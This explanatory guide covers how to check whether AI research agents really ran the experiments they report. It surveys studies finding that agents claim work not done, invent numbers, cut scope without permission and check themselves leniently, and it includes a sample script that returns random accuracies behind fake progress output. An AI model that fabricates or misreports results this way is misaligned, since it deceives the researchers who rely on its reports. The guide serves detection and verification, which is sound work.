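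The reviewers also seldom flagged the same paper. Ninety-five papers had two or more reviews, but the 47 flags were spread over 39 papers, so at most eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer. Flags were concentrated in papers that the reviewers disliked. Reviewers reported a problem in 43.5% of the reviews with the lowest rating and 2.0% of those with the highest rating anyone gave. Weak papers may contain more integrity problems, or reviewers may look harder for problems once they dislike a paper.

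### Whole papers on open problems

Lee and colleagues provide the most recent measurements, from tests of nine agents that were among the strongest available in August 2026. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions that an acceptable follow-up would have to meet. The papers covered fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each agent attempted all 15 follow-ups, for a total of 135 submissions.

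The agents had little practical reason to invent results. They received the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and computers that the scientists had judged adequate. They had no time limit, and the investigators relaunched each agent up to five times to review and improve its work. The instructions included the integrity rules.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model in the test, marked each submission four times against a list of specific questions. A submission passed a question if it passed in at least three of the four markings, and it passed on integrity only if it passed every integrity question. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed on integrity. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions had each fault. One submission can have several faults.

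| Model | Integrity questions passed (%) | Submissions that fail | Numbers contradict the evidence | Paper and code differ | Claims of work not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
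| Claude Opus 5 | 60 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM 5.3 | 54 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All nine | | 114 | 85 | 90 | 68 |

The last column, false claims of completed work, is the closest measure of experiments that were never run. Half of the submissions contained such a claim, but it may concern a minor check and leave the main result intact. Only two submissions, from Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, presented hard-coded results as computed ones, far fewer than the *FABSCORE* figures would suggest. The agents here were newer and started with working code and data, so they may have had less reason to make up results.

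A rule that fails a paper for one wrong answer can make a nearly sound system look bad. If a submission had a 98% chance of passing each of 20 independent questions, it would pass all of them only 67% of the time. The rule explains some of the three best agents' failures. When Lee and colleagues lowered the passing threshold to 90% of the integrity questions, GPT-6 Astra passed on 13 submissions instead of 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on nine each. The other six agents still had no passes, so the strict threshold does not explain their failures.

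GPT-6 Astra's result calls for some caution because the same model was the judge. A model may overrate work that resembles its own, or miss the mistakes it tends to make. As judge, it also recorded only two faults in the seven published categories for its own four failed submissions, so the categories do not explain every failure. But it passed Claude Opus 5.5 on 90% of the integrity questions and Claude Opus 5 on 60%, and a bias towards its own work would not explain that gap between two models from another company.

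Required files were missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, which made them harder to check. The required files included training logs for each seed and a timestamped plan written before the evaluation. Real runs can also produce mismatches and contradictions, the two largest categories in the table, so the 114 failures may include results that were not fabricated.

### How the agents checked their own work

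Lee and colleagues read the full working records of 64 submissions by hand. In 58, the agent had been too lenient in checking itself. It took a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement, or it accepted a result despite evidence against it. (They describe the 64 as a sample from 105 submissions, apparently an earlier total, since nine agents with 15 submissions each make 135.)

One of their examples shows how a real check can support a false report. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but the launch script scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a second script to check that everything had finished, and took the list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A recipient who saw this in a log would be looking at genuine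 output from a check that used an incomplete list.

In 34 of the 64 records, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the work without permission. Either behaviour can weaken a paper but need not make it false, provided the agent reports the change.

When Lee and colleagues compared submissions by the same agent, they found no clear link between the length of a run and its integrity score.

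Having another agent check the results may help more. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, and additional computing for experiments. A main agent could delegate work to subagents (separate sessions of a model) and had explicit instructions to double-check their reports. The investigators later read the raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents committed.

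The investigators found five instances in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent caught all five, and none reached the final papers. The investigators found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them as their experiments failed. They also supplied a script to reproduce every reported result. When the investigators repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

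The papers were poor, and the scientists whose questions the agents had tackled rejected both, so rejection by an expert does not imply that the results were invented. Four of 11 collaborators had expected worse conduct, predicting before the experiments that the agent would misreport or lie about whether an experiment succeeded.

### Why the rates differ

The fabrication rate depends heavily on whether one counts claims or papers. In *FABSCORE*, 21.2% of claims are fabricated, but 69 of the 144 papers contain at least one fabricated claim. The papers have about 48 claims each, so almost every paper would contain a fabricated claim if these were scattered at random. They are instead concentrated in the 69 papers, at about 21 per paper. One simulated evaluation script can supply a whole table. A recipient who confirms that one value was simulated should therefore become much more suspicious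 of the other numbers from that script, and can be somewhat less worried about a package if several randomly chosen numbers have checked out.

Definitions of fabrication differ even more than units. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity in AI research systems, has rules that count it as fabrication if an agent tunes its model on the test set answers and does not disclose this. The accuracy such an agent reports is misleadingly high, but the agent did train a model and measure it. Another rule counts figures as fabrication if nobody can reproduce them from the supplied data files. A rate based on rules like these would not measure how often agents report experiments that never took place.

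Three systems appear in more than one of the studies, so comparing their results can show how much the method alone changes the result. FARS had problems in 10% or 27.9% of its papers, depending on who checked them and what they looked for. For MLR-Agent, the judges in *MLR-Bench* found invented results in eight of ten tasks, while *FABSCORE* found a fabricated claim in half of 30 papers. Different models did parts of the work in the two samples, and chance could account for much of the gap because the first sample had only ten tasks.

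The third is Claude Opus 4.8, which failed on integrity in all 15 of its submissions to Lee and colleagues but misrepresented nothing in the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues followed. Lee and colleagues found a mismatch between paper and code in all 15, but Kirgis and colleagues would count a mismatch as misrepresentation only if it supported a more attractive conclusion. False claims of completed work are a fairer comparison, and Lee and colleagues found those in 9 of the 15 submissions (60%). If the same rate applied to the projects Kirgis and colleagues followed, there would be a 16% chance that neither contained such a claim. Two projects are therefore too few to show that the agent behaved better in them, although the instruction to double-check subagents is a plausible reason it might have.

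Fabrication rates also differ between systems measured by the same method. In *FABSCORE*, the share of fabricated claims ranged from 0.4% for FARS to 50.9% for MLR-Agent. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS benefits from more advanced models and a better division of labour among its agents. Its harness works through the experimental plan one item at a time and checks that each item has left complete output. A later step compares the numbers in the draft with the files they came from. FARS also accepts a clear negative result as publishable, so an agent whose method fails still has something to report. Nobody has removed these features one at a time to see which matter. AI Scientist had a fairly low rate of 13.9% despite using older models, perhaps because it started from working code and fixed datasets.

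None of these rates applies directly to an ordinary conversation in which a user asks a model to run something. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten emulated runs among 26 candidates drawn from answers to calculation problems. They did not count answers that only stated an intention to run code or worked the calculation out by hand, and they did not search the models' private reasoning. They present the ten as proof that models emulate runs, but do not estimate how often it happens.

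## Checking whether anything was executed

Published rates give only a starting estimate, but the execution record can show whether the runs in a particular package took place. Many harnesses keep this record automatically, so asking for it takes little effort. Whoever operated the agent can export it from the harness or the platform that hosted the session. A list of commands in the agent's own report can't replace this record.

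### Matching claimed runs to commands

The recipient first lists every run the report claims, including baselines, ablations and repeated seeds. The list has to come from the report because the agent's launch script may omit some runs, as Claude Fable 5's did. For each run, the recipient looks in the record for the command that started it, its output and its exit status, which is the number a program returns when it stops. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means an error.

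Suppose the recipient of the package on recipes A and B obtains the execution record and finds the following:

| Claimed run | Command in the record | Exit status | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train recipe A, seeds 1–5 | Five `train.py` commands | 0 each time | Five logs, five model files |
| Train recipe B, seeds 1–3 | Three `train.py` commands | 0 each time | Three logs, three model files |
| Train recipe B, seed 4 | One `train.py` command | 1 | Out-of-memory error, no model file |
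| Train recipe B, seed 5 | None | None | None |
| Test all ten models | One `evaluate.py` command | 0 | `results.json` with ten accuracies |

Of the ten training runs, one crashed and another has no command in the record, yet `evaluate.py` wrote ten accuracies. At least two of them cannot be measurements of trained models, so the other eight are doubtful until someone reads the script.

An exit status of 0 can also hide failures. A shell script, a file of commands run in order, normally returns the status of its last command, so nine crashes followed by one success give 0. If one command launches many runs, the recipient needs the output of each run. If the agent sent jobs to a computing cluster, the harness may have recorded only the submission, but the cluster's scheduler records how each job ended. For experiments that query a commercial model, the provider's usage log can serve the same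 purpose.

*#13 Contaminated Numbers*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI model, says that the model and a human co-author published a paper reporting 100 shutdown tests on each of three language models. Afterwards the human asked whether they had run the tests themselves, and they had not. When they checked the rest of the paper against their files, they found code but no saved results for 31 other experiments. Those experiments might have been run, so the two repeated all 31. Nobody has independently confirmed their account.

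### Tool results and typed output

The stored record of a session labels each entry with its source. Each tool call has an identifier, and the harness stores the call's output in a separate entry with the same identifier. The model can type identical output in its reply, but the harness stores it as the model's text, with no matching call. On screen, both may appear as the same grey box of code. If someone copies the conversation into a document, the labels are lost.

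Finding where a number first appears in the record helps identify its source. If 0.850 first appears in a tool result, a program printed it. If it first appears in the model's reply, or in a command the model wrote to put "accuracy 0.850" into a file, the model supplied it. A number the model supplied can still be legitimate, such as an average it calculated from real results or a value from the user's instructions.

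A log file is weaker evidence than the execution record if the agent could write to its folder. The agent can use one command to fill `train.log` with invented text and a second to display it. The second command's output is a genuine tool result, but the model wrote the text. The execution record also shows the first command, so a reader can detect the fabrication. A log on a machine the agent could not write to avoids this weakness, and signed records offer stronger protection.

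Sometimes a third party holds a record of the run. The *SciCode Leaderboard*, part of an agent evaluation project at Princeton, offers encrypted traces of the agents' sessions for download, with instructions for decrypting them.

### When only a chat transcript exists

If the assistant had no code tool, any output it reported was emulated unless the user ran the code and pasted the result back. If it had a code tool, the recipient should ask for the platform's export of the conversation, which may include the tool calls. If the export includes every tool call and none matches a claimed run, the assistant did not execute that run in that conversation.

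A pasted transcript or screenshot usually cannot show whether anything was executed. The recipient should then treat the result as a guess by the model, without accusing anyone of making it up. Asking the sender where the run took place is more useful than questioning the model. If the result is supposed to come from ten training runs on an H100, someone should be able to name the account or machine and produce a bill or usage record.

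### Following a metric back through the code

The execution record in the example shows that `evaluate.py` ran, but the recipient has to read the script to learn what it measured. This is the invented script, without its import lines:

```python
 1  def load_items(path):
 2      try:
 3          return json.load(open(path))
 4      except FileNotFoundError:
 5          return make_items(150)       # mock items for testing
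 6
 7  def accuracy(recipe, seed, items):
 8      for i in range(0, 150, 50):
 9          time.sleep(5)
10          print(f"evaluated {i + 50}/150 items")
11      # in practice, load the model and score its answers
12      base = {"A": 0.85, "B": 0.81}[recipe]
13      return random.Random(f"{recipe}{seed}").gauss(base, 0.015)
14
15  items = load_items("test_items.json")
16  results = {r: [accuracy(r, s, items) for s in range(1, 6)] for r in "AB"}
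17  json.dump(results, open("results.json", "w"))
```

The reader starts at the file that holds the headline number and works backwards. Line 17 writes `results`, which line 16 fills by calling `accuracy` for each recipe and seed. On line 13, `accuracy` returns a random draw from a bell curve centred on `base` with a standard deviation of 0.015. Line 12 sets `base` to 0.85 for recipe A and 0.81 for recipe B, and these values have no earlier source. In a real evaluation, the accuracy would come from comparing a model's answers with the correct ones.

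The other lines make the script look like an evaluation. The function accepts the test items on line 7 but never uses them. Lines 8 to 10 wait five seconds at a time and print progress messages, so the log shows 15 seconds of apparent work per model. According to the comment on line 11, the real step is missing. The script never opens a model file, so it could write ten accuracies when only eight models had been trained. Because the seeds fix the random draws, rerunning the script would give the same ten values.

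Line 15 calls the function in lines 1 to 5, which can fall back to mock data. Even if a real evaluation replaced lines 8 to 13, the accuracy could still be measured on invented questions. The fallback may not have been used, so the reader also has to check whether the test file existed when the script ran.

In a large codebase, searching for words such as `random`, `sleep`, `mock`, `dummy`, `placeholder` and "in practice" finds places to start reading. The search can miss a plain list of numbers assigned to `results`, so it does not replace tracing the metric back to the code that produces it.

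Searching the code for an experiment's name can also give false reassurance. The paper in *#13 Contaminated Numbers* reported the effect of removing a "timing controller". The code contained a component called `TimingController`, so a search found it, but nobody had measured the effect of removing it.

### The Agents4Science code audits

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for AI-led papers, published audits of its submissions' code. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. The conference's *Paper Submissions* page calls the code checks agentic audits, meaning that an AI agent did them. The agent, identified as Claude Code in the reports that name one, looked for missing files, placeholder functions, hard-coded results and differences between paper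 and code. It rated each submission's problems from LOW to CRITICAL.

Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 295 found that the code clearly simulated part of the work. The paper reported using GPT-4 to propose more than 250 candidates for new catalysts and density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for calculating a material's energy, to test them. The code set the formation energy to −0.5 plus a random number between −0.3 and 0.3. Without an OpenAI API key, it returned three hard-coded candidates. A comment beside one stability check read "Random offset for demonstration". The auditor also found result files that none of the code could have produced.

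The paper reported that 82% of candidates were stable, meaning within 0.05 electronvolts per atom of the most stable arrangement. One function in the code draws this distance uniformly from 0 to 0.2, which would make about 25% stable. Another draws it from −0.05 to 0.15 and sets negative values to 0, which would make about 50% stable. Neither is likely to give 82% across 250 candidates, so the figure probably came from somewhere else, but the submitted code doesn't show where.

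Two of the auditor's other arguments are weak. It treated values with 16 decimal places as a sign of placeholder data, although Python routinely prints that many. It also concluded that the pipeline had never run because the script imported a numerical library only near the end of the file. That import is in the block that runs when someone starts the script directly, so the library could still be loaded before the function defined earlier in the file needs it.

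Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 213 examines code to train a small neural network to choose investments in office buildings. The auditor found a real training loop and metrics that the code calculated, but no trained models or main results. A note in the results folder read "training not executed in this environment". One script could fill in missing input data with values from a table in the paper, but those values were assumptions about the buildings, so they do not count as hard-coded results.

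The auditor also found that the evaluation used only the network's last layer, and concluded that the reported results were wrong. But according to the dimensions in the auditor's report, the code should have crashed, because the last layer takes 64 numbers and the script gives it 14. The submitted version therefore probably did not produce the paper's evaluation results, though an earlier version may have. The auditor suspected that last-minute changes had introduced the bugs.

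### What missing code and credentials show

Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 291 gives a CRITICAL rating to a package that contained input and result files but no executable code. The submission's reproducibility statement therefore misdescribed the package. The missing code leaves the results unsupported, but an experiment may still have been run.

Empty credentials prove even less, because people are supposed to remove passwords and access keys before sharing code. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284 lists empty keys as a red flag but notes that they are normal in submitted code. The submission, *BadScientist* by Jiang, Feng and colleagues, presents a system that writes fabricated papers to test AI reviewers. The auditor rated it HIGH, partly because its results were on an external site and the package had no code for calculating the reported statistics.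 Those are real gaps in the evidence, though the external files might fill them.

The auditor also called the experiment impossible to reproduce because it wrongly assumed that GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini did not exist, apparently because its training data was out of date. Bianchi and colleagues had used GPT-5 to review papers for the same conference. The auditor also objected to synthetic results, although the study's stated purpose was to generate fake papers. *BadScientist* later won a best paper award at the conference. The award is weak evidence of whether the experiments ran, but it shows how much an audit and a conference can disagree about a paper.

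A favourable audit rating can also leave open whether an experiment was run. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 53 gives a LOW rating to a study of how AI agents respond to misinformation. The notebook appeared to reproduce the reported statistics from the supplied responses, but those came from an external survey platform, so checking whether the agents had ever answered the questions would require the platform's records. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* mentions that another accepted paper passed a code audit, and the origin of any data that paper's code did not collect would also need a separate check.

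AI auditors make mistakes, so their findings need checking before anyone acts on them. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197 has the wrong year in its audit date. In a separate project, *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, human experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings, leaving about one in six unconfirmed.

### Runs that tested something else

A command can exit with status 0 and still run a different experiment from the one reported. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes an agent that matched a published value almost exactly, but on a different subset of the evaluation data. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the ABE-Ralph system to detect such substitutions when agents reproduce published work.

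ABE-Ralph starts from a structured file, called a contract, that records the original paper's claims and the requirements for a faithful reproduction. It can list the parts the code must contain, the datasets and training procedure, and the metrics and comparisons. One contract, for Dense Passage Retrieval, a method for finding text that answers a question, requires tests on two named datasets. It gives an expected score of 0.78 for finding a relevant passage in the top 20 results, with 0.73 to 0.80 acceptable. The reproduction fails if ordinary keyword search performs as well.

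The contract also limits how the agent may respond to problems. If the computer runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at once, but it may not shrink them from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels. *ReproAgent* (2026) similarly fixes a contract before an agent writes the individual code files. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, explain that a separate check is necessary because a prompt alone does not reliably establish whether the evidence supports a paper's claims.

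Yu and colleagues used ABE-Ralph to reproduce 30 machine-learning methods. They report a 93% rate of successful execution, but only 13 of the 30 runs passed without a fault. The other 17 had 33 faults between them:

| Fault | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment left incomplete | 16 | DDIM, an image generator: a third of the planned conditions completed, with one seed |
| Procedure changed without permission | 6 | PEGASUS, a text summariser: trained from scratch on 50,000 examples instead of starting from the pretrained model |
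| Central method or comparison missing or replaced | 5 | SimCLR, an image-learning method: the comparison methods never ran |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | ViT, an image classifier: an older type of network beat it on a small dataset |
| Results stored under an unexpected name | 2 | GraphSAGE, a method for network data: "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

The attempt to reproduce PPO, a method for training agents by trial and error, shows why each claim needs to be checked against its own execution record. All nine runs on simulated robots, which were meant to test continuous control, crashed. The report still claimed success at continuous control, based on a simpler task with only two possible actions. The execution record for that simpler task would have been genuine, but it would not have supported the claim about continuous control.

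Yu and colleagues also warn about agents that replace a trained component with a lookup of the answer. Their main example is a system that searches for documents and uses them to write answers. According to the paper's summary, the writing component failed and the agent replaced it with exact text matching. In the detailed account, however, the search failed and the model answered from memory, getting 1.8% of answers right, compared with 42.1% when the search worked. Either failure would undermine the experiment, but this is a poor example of a lookup because the two accounts conflict.

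In five of the 17 faulty runs, the only faults were missing parts of the experiment or results under the wrong name, rather than invented results. The four reversals at small scale may have involved accurate measurements, since a small dataset can make a good method look worse than its rivals. In those cases, the mistake may be in applying the conclusion to the original paper.

The automated checks are weaker than the method's description suggests. In the published procedure, the numerical check confirms that the results file contains the expected datasets and method, but it doesn't compare the values. A language model judges the written report against the paper's claims. The code check searches for required components by name, so a component that the program never uses could pass. The contract for Dense Passage Retrieval names no required components, so the code check had nothing to search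 for in that run, which is among the 13 that passed.

Another check has the same problem of relying on text the agent types. In a strict mode, ABE-Ralph stops if the agent has not found the real dataset, but it decides this by searching the agent's output for "DATA_READY". The software also keeps a separate file with the status of each stage and the time some stages took. This file could show that the main experiment was still pending when the agent reported a result, but it does not list individual commands.

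### False alarms

A file of fake accuracies in a `tests` folder is probably a test fixture (mock data for checking code), and is harmless if no reported number depends on it. Tracing each reported metric back through the code shows whether any does. Random numbers also have legitimate uses, such as setting a model's starting parameters or choosing which examples to test. A script may pause because an online service limits how many requests it accepts per minute.

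Declared synthetic data is not a fault in itself, but the recipient should check that the declaration covers the number being checked. For example, a paper might disclose that its training examples are synthetic but not that its evaluation script also replaces the real test set with synthetic data.

Logs can disappear for ordinary reasons. Rented machines often lose their local files when the rental ends, and platforms may delete old sessions. A missing log leaves a claim unconfirmed, but a complete record with no matching command is evidence that the run did not take place in that system. If the logs are gone, the sender may still have model files, the cluster's job history or an invoice for the computing time.

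## Checking hashes, seeds and running times

A recipient who has no logs or execution record can still check parts of a results package by calculation. A file has only one SHA-256 hash, a seed determines the random numbers generated from it, and a processor has a maximum speed. Most of these checks take minutes, and some can rule out a claim.

### How SHA-256 works

SHA-256 pads the file and cuts it into blocks of 64 bytes. It keeps a state of eight 32-bit numbers, which start from fixed values. For each block, it updates the state in 64 rounds. Each round shifts and combines the bits of these numbers, then adds a constant and a value derived from the block. After the last block, it writes out the eight numbers in hexadecimal, 8 characters each, which gives the 64 characters of the hash.

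Each round starts from the result of the previous one. A changed byte alters only part of the state at first, but later rounds spread the difference through all eight numbers. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes that to ef537f25. On average, about half of the 256 bits change, as many as would differ between two unrelated hashes.

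According to NIST, which publishes the hashing standard, it is also computationally infeasible to find a message that has a given hash. So if a model writes an invented hash into a report, nobody can later construct a results file to match it.

### Whether a model can work out a hash

To calculate a hash without a program, a model would need the exact bytes of the file and would have to complete every round without a mistake. SHA-256 performs 64 rounds for each 64-byte block, or about one round per byte. The results file in the example holds ten accuracies in roughly 220 bytes, so hashing it takes four blocks, or 256 rounds. Hashing a saved model with 1 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes about 2 billion rounds.

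In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested how well gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could compute hashes with MD5, an older procedure whose state has only four numbers. Each input was at most 55 bytes long, so it fitted into one block. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy the intermediate numbers from one call to the next.

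Through one provider, the model returned 21 correct hashes and 13 wrong ones. Another 71 runs ended without a hash, including some development runs that the researchers had aborted. Through another provider, the same model returned two wrong hashes and no correct ones. Most failures were bookkeeping errors, such as putting a number in the wrong place. In seven long runs, the model skipped rounds 40 to 47. Even a model that got each step right 99% of the time would get all 196 steps right only about 14% of the time.

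Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which did each calculation three times and returned the majority answer. They report that the two copies could still compute a whole hash, so it is too strong to claim that a language model can never do so. But it took a long chain of calls for one very short input. A model that puts a hash straight into its report has not gone through those steps.

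*Think Fast* (2026) tests what models can compute without writing out intermediate steps. Its hash problems use purpose-built functions that return a number from 0 to 255, so a random guess would be right about once in 256 attempts. A random guess at a SHA-256 hash would be right with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

Models can, however, recall hashes that appear often in their training text. The SHA-256 hash of an empty file, which begins with e3b0c442, appears in much documentation and code. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a benchmark of when models need tools. Some of the easy questions ask for the hash of a well-known string such as "hello", which a model may have memorised. The hard questions use customised hash procedures, so a model cannot have seen the answers.

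*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) measures this kind of memorisation in BLOOM-176B, a language model whose training text is mostly public. It tests whether the model assigns hashes from that text a higher probability than random strings of the same kind. The test reliably detected memorisation once a hash had appeared about 90 times, although one SHA-512 hash, twice as long as a SHA-256 hash, stood out after only 12. Detecting that a model has seen a hash is easier than getting the model to write it out in full, and the hash of a file from a new experiment has not appeared in the training text at all.

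A model's statement that it will compute a hash is not evidence that it did. When Sun and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to consider whether it needed a tool before acting, it wrote that it would call tools but made no valid calls across 2,250 tasks.

### Recomputing the hash

The recipient needs the original file and can then check its hash in three steps:

1. Get the file as an attachment or download, because text pasted from a chat may have lost spaces or line breaks.
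2. Compute the hash before opening the file in a program that might save it again. The command is `sha256sum results.json` on Linux, `shasum -a 256 results.json` on a Mac and `Get-FileHash results.json` in Windows PowerShell.
3. Compare all 64 characters, ignoring differences between capital and small letters.

A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Windows and Linux mark the ends of lines differently, and some programs convert between the two when transferring a file. The sender may have corrected a typo after computing the hash, or hashed a compressed archive instead of the file inside it. The recipient should ask for the sender's own copy and the command that produced the hash. If no version of the file gives the quoted hash and nobody can find a hashing command in the record, the model probably made the hash up. The recipient should then be much more suspicious of the other supposed output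 in the same reply.

Some problems are visible without the file. A SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has 64 characters, all of them digits or letters from a to f, so one that doesn't fit this format is wrong or incomplete. The hash of an empty file begins with e3b0c442. If that hash is listed for a results file, either the file was empty when somebody hashed it or the language model reproduced a familiar hash. Saved models from runs with different seeds should have different hashes. If two have the same hash, they are the same model, perhaps because somebody copied a file or the code didn't use the seed.

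### What a matching hash leaves open

*Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012) describes hashes as a way to detect whether a message has changed since its hash was generated. If a reported hash matches a new file, a program almost certainly hashed that file, so at least one command ran somewhere. But the command accepts any file, so a match doesn't show that the results in the file came from a real experiment.

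The simulated accuracies that `evaluate.py` saves in `results.json` would pass this check, and so would ten accuracies that the model invented and typed into the file before calling the hashing program. A correct hash shows only that the file has not changed since it was hashed, so the recipient still has to find out where the numbers came from.

A hash is more useful when the recipient can compare it with one from an independent source, such as the hashes published with many public datasets. If the hash of the test file in the package matches the published one, the file is the genuine test set and not a collection of mock items, although the script may still not have used it.

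### Looking up commit and run identifiers

Reports often include identifiers that look like hashes. Git, which most software projects use to track versions of their code, identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash that is usually 40 hexadecimal characters long. It computes the hash from the files, the previous commit, the author's name, the dates and the commit message. The recipient of a report can look for the commit by running `git show` followed by the hash in the project's repository.

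If the commit exists, its code should match the report's description. If it is missing, the sender may never have uploaded it, or may have rewritten the project's history, which gives commits new identifiers. The sender can resolve this by uploading the original commit. Finding the commit shows that the code existed, but not that anyone ran it.

A run identifier usually comes from an experiment tracker, a service that collects settings and measurements from runs. Cluster schedulers assign job numbers, and companies that sell access to models may assign an identifier to each request. The recipient cannot recompute these identifiers and has to look them up in the system that issued them. Direct access to the entry is better than a screenshot. The entry should match the start time, duration, settings and results in the report. Many clusters number jobs in sequence, so a job supposedly submitted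 on Tuesday should have a number between Monday's and Wednesday's.

A tracker stores whatever measurements a script sends it, so `evaluate.py` could upload its random accuracies as easily as it saves them to a file. Some trackers also record machine data such as processor and memory use, which can show that the script spent most of the supposed evaluation waiting.

### Replaying a seed

A recipient with the same code, library versions and seed can recompute random choices the code made before training, such as which items went into the test set, the order of the training examples and the model's starting parameters.

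Suppose a report lists items 6, 1, 8 and 14 as four test items chosen from a set numbered 0 to 15, using the toy generator described earlier with seed 7. Rerunning the generator with that seed gives 6, 1, 8 and 11, so the stated generator and seed did not produce the reported list.

Replaying a real split takes only a few lines of code. Suppose the 150 test items in the comparison of recipes A and B came from a pool of 1,000, and the report gives the seed as 7319:

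```python
import random
pool = list(range(1000))
random.Random(7319).shuffle(pool)
print(pool[:150])
```

If the output matches the list in the package, including its order, somebody almost certainly ran this shuffle. A guess would get the first three items right about once in a billion attempts. The match provides no evidence about the training that was supposed to follow.

A model may have memorized the first values that popular seeds produce. With seed 42, for example, Python's `random.random()` starts with 0.639, 0.025 and 0.275, to three decimal places. For popular seeds, the recipient should compare values much later in the sequence or a shuffle specific to the experiment.

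A failed replay does not always mean that the sender invented the list. Libraries sometimes change their shuffling method, and a GPU may produce a different random sequence from a CPU with the same seed. One extra random draw near the start of a script changes every later draw. Files may also load in a different order on another machine, so the same shuffle picks different items. Before drawing a conclusion, the recipient needs the exact code, the library versions and the original order of the data.

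Replaying can also expose a simulated component. In the example, the accuracy for recipe A with seed 1 comes from this expression in `evaluate.py`:

`random.Random("A1").gauss(0.85, 0.015)`

The recipient can run that line alone, without a trained model or test items. If the result matches the reported accuracy to all 16 or so decimal places, the number came from the random generator. A match is stronger evidence than finding the line in the code, because a script can contain a simulation that the final run did not use.

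If a data file is missing but its generator always produces the same bytes from a fixed seed, a recipient can regenerate the file and compare its hash with the one in the report. Sun and colleagues generated their benchmark's tasks from fixed seeds, and they state that rerunning any of the generators produces byte-identical output.

Replaying is less reliable once training starts, because a full rerun can give slightly different results even with the same seed. It also works poorly for experiments that collect answers from a language model. Researchers often set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to 0 so that it always picks the most likely token. Pai and Xian warn that a model served at reduced numerical precision may still give different outputs at this setting.

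### Comparing the duration with the hardware

The report in the example claims that each training run took 4 minutes on one H100. To check this, the recipient can estimate how many arithmetic operations the training required. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, so the total is roughly six operations per parameter per token:

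6 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 × 10⁸ tokens = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training:

1.2 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵ per second = 1,200 seconds = 20 minutes

A run of 4 minutes would have needed five times the processor's maximum speed. At 8-bit precision the H100 is about twice as fast, so the minimum falls to 10 minutes. Nvidia also advertises double that speed for calculations in which half the parameters are zero in a set pattern. Ordinary training cannot use this faster mode, and even if it could, the run would take about 5 minutes.

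An H100 could process at most 40 million tokens in 4 minutes at 16-bit precision, so the run cannot have happened as described. The calculation does not show what happened instead. The agent might have trained each model on a fifth of the stated data, or used several processors and reported one, in which case the run was real but misreported. It could also have invented the whole log.

Real training is well below the processor's maximum speed because the processor spends time moving data and waiting for it. In the 2024 watermark study, training a model with 70 million parameters on 100 million tokens took half an hour on an RTX A6000, another Nvidia processor. That is about 2.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, or about 15% of the card's maximum at 16-bit precision. At 15% of its maximum, an H100 would take more than two hours for each run in the example.

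Larger models usually use the hardware more efficiently, and well-tuned training often reaches 30–50% of the maximum. At that rate, each run in the example would take about 40 to 67 minutes. A claimed time of 25 minutes would be possible in principle but would need an explanation.

The same reasoning works for experiments that send requests to a commercial model. If each request takes 10 seconds, 3,000 requests take more than eight hours when sent one at a time, or 25 minutes with 20 running in parallel. The recipient can check whether the script sent requests in parallel and whether the provider's limits allowed that many.

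### Reading the times in a log

The order of events can rule out some accounts of a run. A model file must exist before a script can evaluate it, and a results file cannot contain scores from an evaluation that has not started. Overlapping runs need an explanation if the report mentions only one GPU. Two runs can share an H100 if both fit in its memory, but they usually slow each other down.

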